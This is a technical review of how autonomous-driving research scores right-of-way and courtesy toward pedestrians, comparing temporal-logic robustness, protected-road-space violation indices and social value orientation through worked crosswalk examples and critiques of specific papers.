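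More recent rules for pedestrians mostly concern safety margins. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving systems, includes five rules on vulnerable road users. They require the car to avoid collisions, to keep a minimum distance from people on and off the road, and to keep a minimum time to collision. The remaining rule requires the car to slow down sufficiently if it is approaching someone above a set speed and will soon come too close. This rule encourages steady braking like Car B's. But none of the five rules depends on who has priority, so a pedestrian who steps out against a red light counts the same as one on a zebra crossing. None of these studies has a priority table for pedestrians like the one for vehicles.

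### From true or false to a number

A true-or-false formula gives the same result for a car that stops half a metre past the stop line at a red light and one that drives straight through. Signal temporal logic can distinguish them because its predicates compare measured quantities, such as distance or speed, with a threshold. If *d* is the distance from the car's front to the stop line, positive before the line and negative past it, then "the front is behind the line" becomes *d* ≥ 0.

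The number for a whole formula is its robustness, a signed number for how far a trajectory is from breaking the formula (if positive) or from satisfying it (if negative). A program computes it from the inside out:

| Expression | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Predicate *f* ≥ 0 | The value of *f* |
| not φ | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two |
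| always φ | The smallest value of φ over the time interval |
| eventually φ | The largest value of φ over the time interval |

Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas. "And" takes the smaller value because both parts must hold. "Always" takes the smallest value over time because it is an "and" across every moment. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest value because one success is enough. "If φ then ψ" has no separate line because it is defined as "not φ, or ψ".

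*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) turns robustness into a violation index by keeping only the negative part and dropping the minus sign. A robustness of −3 becomes a violation of 3, and any positive robustness becomes 0.

Manas and colleagues suggest that robustness is useful for vague duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, because it shows the margin, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

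### Scoring the three cars

Suppose that the crosswalk rule is "while the pedestrian has priority, the car's front stays behind the line":

G(she has priority → *d* ≥ 0).

If we treat her priority as either true or false, and it lasts until she leaves the car's path at about 4.1 s, the robustness is the smallest value of *d* up to that time. All three cars only move forward, so *d* is smallest at the end of that period.

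| Car | Position at 4.1 s | Robustness | Violation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 m past the line | −16 m | 16 m |
| B | About 2 m before the line | About +2 m | 0 |
| C | A little over 0.5 m before the line | A little over +0.5 m | 0 |

The order is sensible because car A fails badly, car B passes comfortably and car C only just passes. The positive numbers separate cars B and C, which the violation index does not. Training only on the index therefore does not reward a policy for driving like car B rather than car C.

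The result for car C depends on when the pedestrian's priority ends, even if neither of them behaves differently. If her priority lasts until she reaches the kerb, at about 5 s, and car C keeps rolling at 1.1 m/s, the car will be about half a metre past the line by then. Its robustness will be about −0.5 m, so it will have violated the rule.

### What the sixteen metres measure

Car A's score of −16 m is the distance it drove past the line before her priority ended, so it doesn't measure how badly the car treated her. The car wronged her by entering the crosswalk when it did, and what it did 10 m further on made no difference to her.

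This can produce strange results. If she stops at the edge of car A's path for two seconds before walking on, she clears the path at 6.1 s, when the car is 36 m past the line, so her caution more than doubles the car's violation. If the car brakes hard after passing her and stops 5 m beyond the line, its score is only −5 m, although it cut her off in the same way.

A predicate based on time avoids this. For example, the time gap could be the time the car reaches the line minus the time she leaves its path. Car A's gap is 2.5 − 4.1 = −1.6 s, regardless of what the car does after the line. Car C's gap is +0.4 s.

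The two measures can also rank cars differently. A fourth car, D, starts closer, drives at a steady 5 m/s and reaches the line at 2.1 s. When she leaves its path, car D is 10 m past the line, so its robustness is −10 m and it seems to have behaved better than car A. But its time gap of −2.0 s is worse than car A's. It isn't obvious which ranking is right, because car D arrives earlier in her turn, while car A arrives at twice the speed and would hit her much harder. Someone who wants speed to count has to build it into the predicate.

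Chang and colleagues had the opposite problem, a score that stops growing. For their rule that a car must stay on the drivable part of the road, they measured how much of the car's area was outside it. That area stops increasing once the whole car is outside, so they added the square of the car's distance from the road to keep the score rising. The extra distance matters for this rule because a car deep in a field has left the road more seriously than one on the verge. Distance mostly doesn't matter for the crosswalk rule, so a programmer has to decide for each rule whether it is a good measure of severity.

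### Only the worst moment counts

Because "always" takes the smallest value, robustness depends only on the worst moment. A car that crosses the line by 1 m for an instant while a pedestrian has priority has a robustness of −1 m, and so does a car that stays there for her entire crossing and forces her to walk around it. The "and" that joins the rules for different pedestrians also takes the smallest value, so a car that cuts off five pedestrians by the same margin gets the same score as if it had cut off one.

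In an example from Halder and colleagues, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Two trajectories go around it and leave the lane by the same distance, but only one returns. Both trajectories have the same ordinary robustness for "stay in the lane", so a planner using that measure alone would not favor the one that returns. Measuring only the duration of a violation, however, leaves out how far the car strayed.

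One repair is to average over time instead of taking the worst moment. This works for a simple "always" rule, but some versions also average across conditions joined by "and", which is misleading. Halder and colleagues describe two rules, one with a robustness of −100 and the other +0.1. The average is about −50, so barely satisfying one rule makes the violation of the other look half as large.

Their own repair combines distance and time within each predicate and keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum everywhere else. For each moment of a breach, the program calculates a total at every later moment of the same breach by adding the depth of the violation then to the elapsed time multiplied by a weight. It uses the largest total. The planner shortens violations when the weight is high and keeps them shallow when it is low.

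This is a clear improvement for staying in a lane, but it would make the measure worse for the crosswalk rule as written above. Car A's breach of *d* ≥ 0 continues after she has left, because the car never comes back behind the line. With a six-second plan, its score would be worse than −35 m, because it would include the distance the car drives after her priority has ended. A programmer could fix this by defining the predicate so that the breach ends when she is clear.

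For their rules on clearance from other vehicles, Chang and colleagues tried adding up violations over time instead of taking the worst moment. This changed only six of their benchmark's choices between pairs of trajectories. In contrast, 69 choices changed when they redefined a predicate in the rule on staying on the correct side of the road, so that it checked only the car's centre instead of its whole outline. This suggests that how a programmer defines a predicate can matter more than how the program combines its values over time. However, the clearance rules rank fairly low in the benchmark and so decide few of the choices.

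The minimum is also hard to use in planners that improve a trajectory through many small adjustments, because most adjustments don't affect the worst moment and so leave the score unchanged. Several researchers have replaced the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, which change with small adjustments at any moment but no longer give the exact robustness.

### Metres, seconds and priority values

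"And" and "or" compare the numbers on either side, which may have different units. If a rule requires a car to stay 2 m from a pedestrian and 1.5 s from a collision, the program takes the smaller of a number of metres and a number of seconds. Measuring the distance in centimetres instead of metres could change which part decides the score, even though the driving is the same.

The crosswalk rule has this problem too, but it doesn't show in the score of −16 m, which treats her priority as either true or false. Suppose the programmer instead measures her priority by the distance she still has to walk to clear the car's path. The rule means "she does not have priority, or the front is behind the line", and "or" takes the larger value. At 2.7 s, car A is 2 m past the line and she has 2 m left to walk, so both values are −2 m. After that, the car's value keeps falling, but hers rises towards zero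 and is the one that counts. Car A's robustness is therefore about −2 m instead of −16 m. If the programmer measures her remaining walk in seconds, the result is about −1.5, which is in neither metres nor seconds.

The German priority values are even harder to use in this way. A car on a priority road has a value of 5 and one at a give-way sign has a value of 2, but the difference of 3 has no unit because the values only rank vehicles. They can be used to decide whether the duty to give way applies, but not to measure the degree of violation.

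The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical or maximum value, so that all of them share the same range. This removes the units, but choosing the divisors is still a judgement about how many metres count as much as one second. Halder and colleagues instead sort each rule's violations into levels of severity. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might belong to the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h belongs to a higher one. This avoids converting metres into seconds, but they have to decide which rule takes priority.

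### Rules that never apply

The rule "if a pedestrian has priority, the car stays behind the line" is vacuously true when no pedestrian comes near the crosswalk, because its condition is never met. If that condition is treated as either true or false, the robustness is then infinite, the best possible score, even though the car never had to give way. A car whose sensors miss a pedestrian gets the same score if the scoring program relies on those sensors.

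The 90% compliance figure for the German stop-sign rule has this problem. Maierhofer and colleagues note that it is rather low, given that most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign. Those vehicles complied automatically. If, say, only one vehicle in five had faced the sign, a 10% violation rate overall would mean that half of the drivers who had to stop didn't.

Vacuous truth also affects the formula for Rule 170. By the usual conventions of logic, the duty to give way applies only if the car is watching *and* someone is crossing. A car that never watches therefore never breaks the rule. In their explanation of the formula, Schwammberger and Alves say that watching is always necessary, so they evidently meant

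□ (watch ∧ (cross → give way)).

The formulas differ only by a pair of brackets, but an inattentive car counts as fully compliant under one and as constantly violating the rule under the other. Mistakes like this are easy to miss, and user studies have raised doubts about how well people understand such formulas.

Reporting violations as a share of yielding opportunities corrects for vacuous truth, where a vehicle satisfies the rule because it never had to yield. Robustness does not include the number of opportunities, so the examiner needs both the robustness value and the violation share.

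### Scoring what could happen next

Ordinary robustness also doesn't account for what the car can still do. A car 3 m before the line has a robustness of +3 m whether it is standing still or approaching at 10 m/s. But the moving car would have to brake at almost 17 m/s² to stop in time, which is beyond ordinary brakes and tyres, so it is about to break the rule.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, proposed a measure that distinguishes such cases. Their program generates many possible movements of the car over the next second and a half and checks the predicate at each step of each one. It then calculates *P*, the average share of these futures in which the predicate keeps its present truth value. If the predicate is true now, its score is

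(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min),

where *P*min and *P*max are the lowest and highest values of *P* in the data for cases where the predicate is true. If the predicate is false now, the program uses the extremes for false cases and puts a minus sign in front. All scores therefore lie between −1 and +1. The car approaching at 10 m/s would score close to 0, because it crosses the line almost at once in every future it can physically achieve. The stationary car would score much higher.

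This also removes the problem with car A's 16 m. A car moving forward past the line will stay past it in every likely future, so the predicate "front behind the line" scores about −1 whether the car is 3 m or 16 m beyond. But past the line, the measure no longer distinguishes mild breaches from serious ones. It is most informative before the car reaches the line, while the car can still change the outcome.

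Generating 1,000 futures for every score is slow, so Lin and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate the score from the current positions and speeds. The model took about 4 milliseconds per predicate and almost never gave the wrong sign. The new scores also used more of the scale than the older handmade ones, with a range of 1.98 compared with 0.18 for the predicate that a vehicle occupies a single lane.

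Even on a common scale, the same score can mean different things for different predicates. A score of +1 means that the predicate stays true in 99% of futures for "in the same lane", but in 46% for "cutting in", which is soon over. These shares also depend on which futures the program generates. Lin and colleagues drew the car's final speed and sideways position evenly from a wide range, so *P* reflects what the car could do more than what its driver is likely to do.

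The measure was tested on German motorway rules, where it helped a planner keep to the rules more robustly than the human drivers in the recordings did. Using it at a crosswalk would also require a good model of how the pedestrian might move, because she can stop or turn back within a step, and whether she does may depend on the car.

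## How does an index built on protected road space work?

An index built on protected road space assigns each road user a right-of-way area, a region that others must not enter. It measures a violation as the overlap between the ego vehicle and another road user's area. The same calculation covers merges, lane changes and crossings, so programmers don't have to write a formula for each rule. However, the result depends on how large each area is, where it lies and which road user it is assigned to.

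### Owning road for a few seconds

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, defined right of way as a preferential right to use a certain area at a certain time. They based their method on four principles:

1. Right of way exists only between road users whose paths may conflict.
2. An area has one owner at any moment, and others keep out unless the owner lets them in.
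3. If there is an accident in the area, the non-owner is responsible.
4. Some areas are forbidden to everyone else, while the owner can hand over a negotiable area.

When one car follows another, the car in front has a protected stretch of road behind it. A car changing lanes must stay out of that stretch and out of an area ahead of the car it will cut in front of.

Owning road space doesn't entitle anyone to cause a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the Mobileye safety model that Zhao and colleagues were trying to improve on. The paper states that "right of way is given, not taken". In its example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car that is stuck in the junction against a red light, if there is enough distance to do so.

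Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving*, applied owned areas to junctions without signals. Their program projects a car on one road onto the other road's lane, as if one car were following the other. If both cars are going straight, the closer one has priority and owns an area behind it of length

*F* = *v*₂*ρ* + *v*₂²/(2*b*) − *v*₁²/(2*a*),

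or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the first and second cars, *a* and *b* are their maximum braking rates, and *ρ* is the reaction time. The area has to hold the second car's reaction distance and braking distance, minus the distance the first car covers while braking. If both cars travel at 10 m/s with equal brakes, the braking distances cancel. A reaction time of 1 s then leaves 10 m.

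Several of the same researchers then wrote a fuller procedure for interacting with human road users, *Three Principles to Determine the Right-of-Way for AVs* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It combines three principles for safer driving with nine steps for communicating and deciding who goes first. The researchers derived the rules from how human drivers resolve conflicts, and meant them to be unambiguous and to need very little communication, so that people and autonomous vehicles could easily understand each other.

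### A box that grows with speed

Xiao Wang, who worked on both the junction strategy and the three principles, later led a team that turned owned areas into a violation index. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, gave each road user an "absolute right-of-way area". It is a box that starts at the vehicle's position, is as wide as the vehicle and extends ahead of it by

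*L* = *v*²/(2*a*max) × 1/(1 + *kD*),

where *v* is the vehicle's speed, *a*max its maximum deceleration, *D* the traffic density and *k* an adjustable coefficient. The first factor is the distance the vehicle needs to stop under full braking. The second shortens the box in heavy traffic.

The formula gives these results for different road users, assuming a car can decelerate at 5 m/s² and a pedestrian at 2 m/s².

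| Road user | Speed | Box on an empty road | Box when *kD* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 m/s | 40 m | 20 m |
| Car | 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m |
| Pedestrian, normal pace | 1.4 m/s | 0.49 m | 0.25 m |
| Pedestrian, slow pace | 0.8 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.08 m |
| Pedestrian waiting | 0 | None | None |

Braking distance is a reasonable basis for the protected box between cars. A driver who pulls out 8 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s and stops there will cause a crash even if the other driver brakes perfectly. But the box is too short for real drivers because it leaves out reaction time. With a reaction time of 1 s, a car at that speed needs 20 m to stop.

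The 2019 junction strategy protected much more space. Suppose a car going straight at 10 m/s has priority over one turning at 5 m/s. Xing and colleagues allowed the car with priority a reaction time of 1 s and gentle braking at 2 m/s², which gives it 33 m of protected road ahead. The turning car could enter part of that distance with the other car's consent. With their maximum braking rate of 6 m/s², the 2025 box would be only 8.3 m long.

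The difference grows with traffic density, because the protected space shrinks while the stopping distance stays the same. At *kD* = 1, a car travelling at 10 m/s still needs at least 10 m to stop but has only 5 m of protected space. The adjustment reflects the smaller gaps that drivers accept in heavy traffic, but it also builds that habit into the measure, much as thresholds fitted to recorded driving do.

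### Who is intruding on whom?

Because braking distance increases with the square of speed, a driver who doubles her speed gets four times as much protected road. The formula doesn't account for the speed limit, so a driver gains protected road by speeding. A slower pedestrian gets less protected road, although she needs the crosswalk for longer.

When the pedestrian on the crosswalk reaches the edge of car A's path at 2.0 s, the car is 5 m from the line. Its box is 10 m long, so the box already covers the crosswalk. By this measure she is about to intrude on the car's area, although she has right of way under all four legal texts.

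If she stops at the edge to avoid being hit, her speed falls to zero and her box disappears. Car A then drives past without overlapping anything, so the index records no violation, even though the car forced her to stop.

Drivers can lose their protection in the same way. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in at 7 m/s, 6 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The other car's box is 10 m long, so the overlap is 4 m deep. Its driver reacts instantly and brakes at 5 m/s², the hardest the formula allows for, until the speeds match 0.6 s later. By then the gap is 5.1 m and the box has shrunk to 4.9 m, so the overlap is gone. Under Yu and colleagues' "No Changes" principle, that braking would be the evidence that the lane change disturbed the other driver.

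The direction of the box is also a problem. Zhao and colleagues gave the leading car the road behind it because the follower has to keep its distance. The 2025 box extends only forwards, so the ego vehicle can tailgate another car without touching its area. If a driver tailgates the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle is penalized for being inside that driver's box.

These results come from what the box leaves out, not from measurement error. The box accounts for speed, braking and density, but not for signs, signals, crosswalks or who arrived first. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a legal monitor that checked 20 driving systems at a Chinese competition, on real roads with simulated traffic added. Misunderstanding right of way was one of the two dominant kinds of failure, along with breaking the rules on road markings. A system that misjudges right of way could stay out of every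 box and still go first when it should have waited.

### A missing sine

Wang and colleagues define the box as running from *x* to *x* + *L* cos *θ* along the *x* axis, where *θ* is the vehicle's heading, and from half a vehicle's width below *y* to half a width above it along the *y* axis. For a vehicle driving along the *x* axis, cos *θ* is 1 and the box is correct.

For a vehicle heading at 60 degrees to that axis, the cosine is 0.5, so the box has half its proper length, and it still points along the *x* axis instead of along the vehicle's path. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the box has no length. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so the upper limit is below the lower limit and no point satisfies the definition, which leaves an oncoming car with no protected area.

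The error hardly matters for lane changes on a straight road if the *x* axis follows the road. The policy limits its heading angle to between −0.5 and 0.5, and if those are radians, the box keeps at least 88% of its length. The error is serious at a junction, where two vehicles' paths can cross at a large angle, which is the case Wang and colleagues use to introduce the area. A pedestrian crossing the road at a right angle would lose her entire half metre.

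A programmer can fix this by rotating the whole box. The far end of its centre line should be at

(*x* + *L* cos *θ*, *y* + *L* sin *θ*),

with half the width on either side of that line. The software may already do this, in which case the mistake is only in the printed formula. Anyone who builds the index from the paper would still get the wrong box.

The starting point is also unclear, because "position" could mean the centre of the vehicle or its front. If it means the centre, the first 2.25 m of the box lie inside a 4.5 m long car, and at speeds below about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) the box would not extend past the front bumper.

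### Paying only for change

During training, the policy loses points when it enters another vehicle's box. The formula is

*r* = −*w* × Δ*A* × (1 + e^(−*βT*)),

where *w* is a weight, Δ*A* is the change in the overlapping area, *T* is the time since the program first detected the overlap, and *β* sets how quickly the last factor decays. That factor starts at 2 and falls towards 1, so it never reaches zero. A change long after first contact costs half as much as one at the start.

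Wang and colleagues intended this to make the car respond promptly by slowing down or changing lanes. But while the overlap stays constant, Δ*A* and the penalty are both zero. A car can therefore stay 4 m deep in another road user's area for a minute without losing more points.

The effect of leaving depends on whether Δ*A* can be negative, which the paper doesn't specify. In the cut-in above, the overlap is 4 m deep and 1.8 m wide, or 7.2 m². Suppose it appears all at once, *w* is 1 per square metre and *β* is 1 per second.

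| What the car does next | Total cost if a shrinking overlap earns points back | Total cost if every change loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the area | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Leaves after 2 s | 6.2 | 22.6 |

A sign gives a car that has intruded on protected space a reason to leave, which must be what the team wanted. Without one, the car does best to stay where it is.

Even the signed version can reduce a penalty in strange ways. When the other driver brakes, the box and the overlap both shrink, so the other driver's action removes at least three-quarters of the ego vehicle's penalty. Entering slowly can also reduce the penalty. If a car first touches the box with one corner and waits three seconds before moving in, each further square metre adds about 1.05 points to the penalty instead of 2.

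A penalty on the overlap itself, added up over time, would be larger for a car that stays in the protected space than for one that intrudes briefly.

### One name for two scores

The policy comes from two algorithms, a reinforcement learning algorithm called TD3 and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 50 candidate sets of parameters, scores each one on simulated driving, and combines and mutates the better ones for up to 100 generations. The result gives TD3 a better starting point.

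The genetic algorithm's fitness score is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency, comfort and a "social compliance" score. Wang and colleagues calculate social compliance here from the number and severity of right-of-way violations, which is close to what most readers would expect the term to mean.

The paper later defines the social compliance value as the weighted sum of all five parts of the reward, which are keeping to a reference speed, smooth acceleration, time to collision, the overlap penalty and how the drive ends. A safe arrival scores 100 points, a collision scores −60 and ending in the wrong lane scores −40.

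By the second definition, a car that stops for a pedestrian loses social compliance because it falls below its reference speed. With the weight used above, a car could cut in six times as in the example, never leave any of the areas, and lose about 86 points, which is less than it earns by arriving safely. Whether a policy should be able to trade violations for other goals is a question about how the policy uses the index. Here the trade also makes the score hard to interpret, since a high value may reflect courtesy or just a fast, smooth trip.

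If the second score goes into the fitness formula, speed, comfort and safety each count twice. The main results are a simple count of violations rather than either score, with no definition of how much overlap, or how long an overlap, counts as one violation.

### The test in simulated traffic

Wang and colleagues trained and tested their policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a town map with multilane roads, junctions and roundabouts. They added 100 vehicles on autopilot, which obeyed traffic lights and avoided basic collisions. At each step, the policy chose to change lanes left, change lanes right or follow the car ahead, then set a heading and an acceleration.

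They compared it with four baselines over 100 episodes. All four are forms of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. DQfD also learns from expert demonstrations, and BC+D3QN starts by imitating a driver. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two averages before it.

| Method | Average violations | Average lane changes | Violations per lane change |
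|---|---|---|---|
| DulDQN | 9.8 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| DDQN | 8.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| DQfD | 8.2 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| BC+D3QN | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The drop from 5.6 to 1.8 is the reported 67.9% reduction. The policy's average speed of 15.4 m/s was the highest of the five, so slow driving doesn't explain the drop.

The policy changed lanes much less often, but per lane change it committed about as many violations as DDQN and more than DQfD. This ratio is crude, because some violations probably happened at junctions or while the car stayed in its lane. Still, it suggests that the policy mostly avoided situations where the car could cut someone off, and that its lane changes were no more courteous. Staying in lane is a good way to avoid bothering people on a multilane road, but it doesn't help at a crosswalk, where the car meets the pedestrian whether or not it changes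 lanes.

The advantage held at all three traffic densities.

| Vehicles per km | Best baseline | Wang and colleagues | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 73% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 71% |
| 150 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 73% |

Comparisons within a row are fair because the boxes were calculated in the same way for both methods. Comparisons between rows are harder because the boxes shrink as traffic gets denser. The paper gives no value for *k*, but suppose that *kD* is 1 at 100 vehicles per km. A car travelling at 10 m/s would then have a 6.3 m box in the lightest traffic and a 4 m box in the heaviest. With a box of fixed length, the number of violations would probably have risen more steeply with density.

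The experiment is weak evidence that the index caused the improvement. The team removed two other parts of the system, one at a time. Violations rose to 2.2 without the module that interprets surrounding traffic and to 2.5 without the genetic algorithm, both still less than half the best baseline's 5.6. The team did not remove the right-of-way penalty, which was the obvious test. It is also unclear whether the baselines trained with that penalty, and none of them used TD3, so the choice of algorithm might explain much of the gap.

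The team used one random seed for all experiments. A seed fixes the random choices in a simulation, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different seeds. Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky trips, but it can't show whether one method had a lucky training run.

Wang and colleagues write that drivers should be courteous to vulnerable road users, and mention pedestrians waiting at the kerb. But they describe only vehicles in the test traffic, and the policy's inputs cover only the ego vehicle and surrounding vehicles. The 1.8 violations are therefore evidence about how the policy treats other vehicles.

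### Reserving the crosswalk

A repaired index should first determine who has priority and then reserve the road that person needs. For the pedestrian facing car A, that is the part of the crosswalk in the car's path. Her speed affects how long she needs that space, but it shouldn't change the size of the space reserved for her.

Parts of such an index already exist. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) assigns priority by location, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pedestrians and cyclists on a crosswalk get the highest value, regardless of speed. At a junction without signals or signs, a vehicle's value depends on how close it is to the stop line.

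The Chinese monitor that checks crosswalks square by square uses a similar method for vehicles at junctions. Yu and colleagues mark a check area on the path of any vehicle with higher priority and draw a virtual stop line for the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle commits a violation if it is crossing that line while the other vehicle is in the check area. The line and the area come from the map and the priority rules, so a slow vehicle gets as much protection as a fast one.

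Under their pedestrian rule, a car commits no violation if the pedestrian jumps back soon enough, which is the weakness described earlier. A reservation can fix this if it begins when she steps onto the crosswalk and lasts until she has cleared the car's path, even if she stops on the way. Car A then commits a violation when it crosses the line at 2.5 s, whether she keeps walking or freezes at the edge. Cars B and C do not, though car C would if the reservation lasted until she reached the far kerb.

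If she retreats to the pavement, the program needs a rule for telling whether she changed her mind or the car scared her off. Releasing the crosswalk automatically would restore the old weakness. The program could instead keep the reservation if the car was not slowing down when she turned back.

The reservation also needs an exception for someone who steps out too late. Braking distance is better used here, to judge whether the car could have stopped. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and ordinary braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 22 m to stop. A car 25 m away when the person steps out would have to respect the reservation, while one 10 m away might be excused.

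Measuring severity only by the total time spent in the reserved area would favour fast drivers. A car 4.5 m long takes 0.75 s to clear a crosswalk 3 m deep at 10 m/s, but only about 0.38 s at 20 m/s, so the faster car would get half the penalty. Duration is a sensible measure for a car that stops on the crosswalk and blocks it. For a car that cuts across in front of someone, the index could count the entry as one violation and grade it by the time gap and the car's speed.

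Reserving too much road is also a problem because it delays traffic. In simulations, Xing and colleagues compared their strategy with their version of Mobileye's rule, which lets only one vehicle into the junction at a time. Under that rule, traffic became congested at 200 vehicles per lane per hour, with an average delay of about 20 s. Under their strategy, which allows two vehicles in the junction if their paths don't conflict, traffic didn't become congested until about 400. These simulations had no pedestrians, but the same reasoning supports reserving one lane's width of a wide crosswalk at a time instead of closing all of it.

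A pedestrian's reservation must begin while she is still waiting at the kerb, at least where drivers are required to give way to her. The program would therefore need data on where people wait as well as where they cross. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) offers a simple way to mark such places. For one junction, the researchers drew four zones by hand and gave each an indicator that is 1 when a pedestrian is inside it and 0 otherwise. They used the zones to predict where pedestrians would walk, but a programmer could define a similar zone on the pavement and use it to trigger the reservation.

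Only one of those four zones was a marked zebra crossing. People crossed at the other three without one, and a car that gives way there may be following custom instead of a priority rule.

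## How can courtesy be measured where the law is silent?

The priority rules reserve no right-of-way area for someone waiting between parked cars, so a measure of courtesy needs another basis. Researchers have used how much worse off the car leaves the other person, how much weight a driver gives to other people's interests, how closely the car passes, and who made the situation riskier.

### What the car costs someone else

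Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, measured the inconvenience a car causes another driver as

max{0, *C* − *C*alt},

where *C* is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and *C*alt is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation. The planner adds this term, multiplied by a weight λ, to the car's own costs. The zero means that the car earns nothing for leaving someone better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people mind losses more than they value gains.

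The result depends on which alternative is used. Three were tried, and the table applies each to two pedestrians, counting only seconds of delay. In the first case, the woman on the crosswalk stops at the edge of car A's path for 1.25 s while it goes by. In the second, a woman between parked cars needs 5 s to cross a street where cars pass every 2 s. The stream will end in 20 s. The next car could stop for her within 5 s, but it drives past.

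| Alternative | Cost of car A | Cost of the car that drives past |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not there | 1.25 s | 0 |
| The car does whatever helps her most | 1.25 s | 15 s |
| The car keeps doing what it was doing | 0 | 0 |

Car A is perfectly courteous by the standard in the last row because it was already driving at that speed. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. When a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of their courteous car, the car went first under this alternative and slowed down under the other two.

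Measuring the delay a car causes by imagining the road without it doesn't work for the woman waiting to cross between parked cars. Removing any one car from the stream leaves a gap of only 4 s, which is too short for her to cross. No single car therefore counts as delaying her, although together they keep her at the kerb.

Comparing the car with a perfect helper gives sensible results in both cases but sets a demanding standard. In one simulation, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the human driver could get through. Sun and colleagues say this may not be practical on a real road, and they do not resolve how a car can be courteous to many people at once.

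Delay alone doesn't distinguish car B, which stopped for the pedestrian, from car C, which rolled through just behind her, because neither delays her. If she hurries her last two steps because car C is closing in, she even arrives sooner. The cost therefore has to include how safe she feels. Sun and colleagues' safety cost is *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance to the other vehicle. As she steps clear, car B is 2.3 m from the line and car C is 0.6 m from it, which gives costs of 0.10 and 0.55.

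Some evidence suggests that drivers act on a cost like this. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested them on another 53. The version with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones than the version without it. But the weight λ remains hard to set, and copying it from human drivers would make the car only as courteous as they are.

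### An angle between selfish and altruistic

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to drivers with the formula

utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other's reward.

At *φ* = 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other person's reward. At 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other person's loss.

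To estimate the angle, the program predicts how a driver would move at each of several candidate angles and picks the angle whose prediction best matches the observed movement. In 92 recorded motorway merges, estimating the angle this way reduced the error in predicted positions by 25% compared with a model that ignored interaction, while assuming that everyone was egoistic reduced it by only 5%. This is good evidence that the angle helps predict what drivers will do when cars merge, but the recordings included no pedestrians.

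It is much harder to read the angle off a single choice. If cars B and C both accelerate back to 10 m/s at 2 m/s², car B loses about 0.8 s compared with car C. Suppose that its full stop spares the pedestrian discomfort worth *b* seconds to her. A driver then prefers to stop like car B if

tan *φ* > 0.8/*b*.

If *b* is 0.8 s, anyone above 45° stops. If *b* is 0.4 s, the threshold rises to 63°, and a driver who cares about her as much as he cares about himself will roll through like car C. An observer can't infer the angle of car C's driver without deciding how much her discomfort matters.

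### Selfish or in a hurry?

Wang and colleagues object that judging drivers' ethics from driving data is unfair, because the urgency of a trip heavily influences how people drive. Suppose a driver at 60° normally stops like car B, with *b* at 0.8 s. Today he is taking someone to hospital, and each second is worth three times as much to him. Under the formula, his threshold rises from 45° to about 72°, so he rolls through. An observer who doesn't know about the passenger wrongly concludes that his angle is below 45°.

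Schwarting and colleagues' results support the objection. *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* describes the orientation as a personality trait that is stable over time and across situations. But in one of the recorded merges, a driver's estimated angle was egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers also seemed more competitive than those already in the lane. Their need to get over before their lane ends explains this better than a difference in character does.

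Defenders of the angle can reply that it describes what a driver is doing now, and that a car waiting to merge only needs to know whether the other driver will open a gap. I think this is a sound defense of using the angle for prediction, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use the angle to grade people.

Wang and colleagues prefer to count right-of-way violations, which avoids guessing at motives, but the driver on the way to hospital would have a higher count too. Autonomous vehicles mostly avoid this problem, because their developers choose the angle and can know how urgent the trip is.

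### How close is too close?

In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) lists them as intimate (up to 0.45 m), personal (to 1.2 m), social (to 3.6 m) and public. A courtesy index could count how often a car enters the inner zones.

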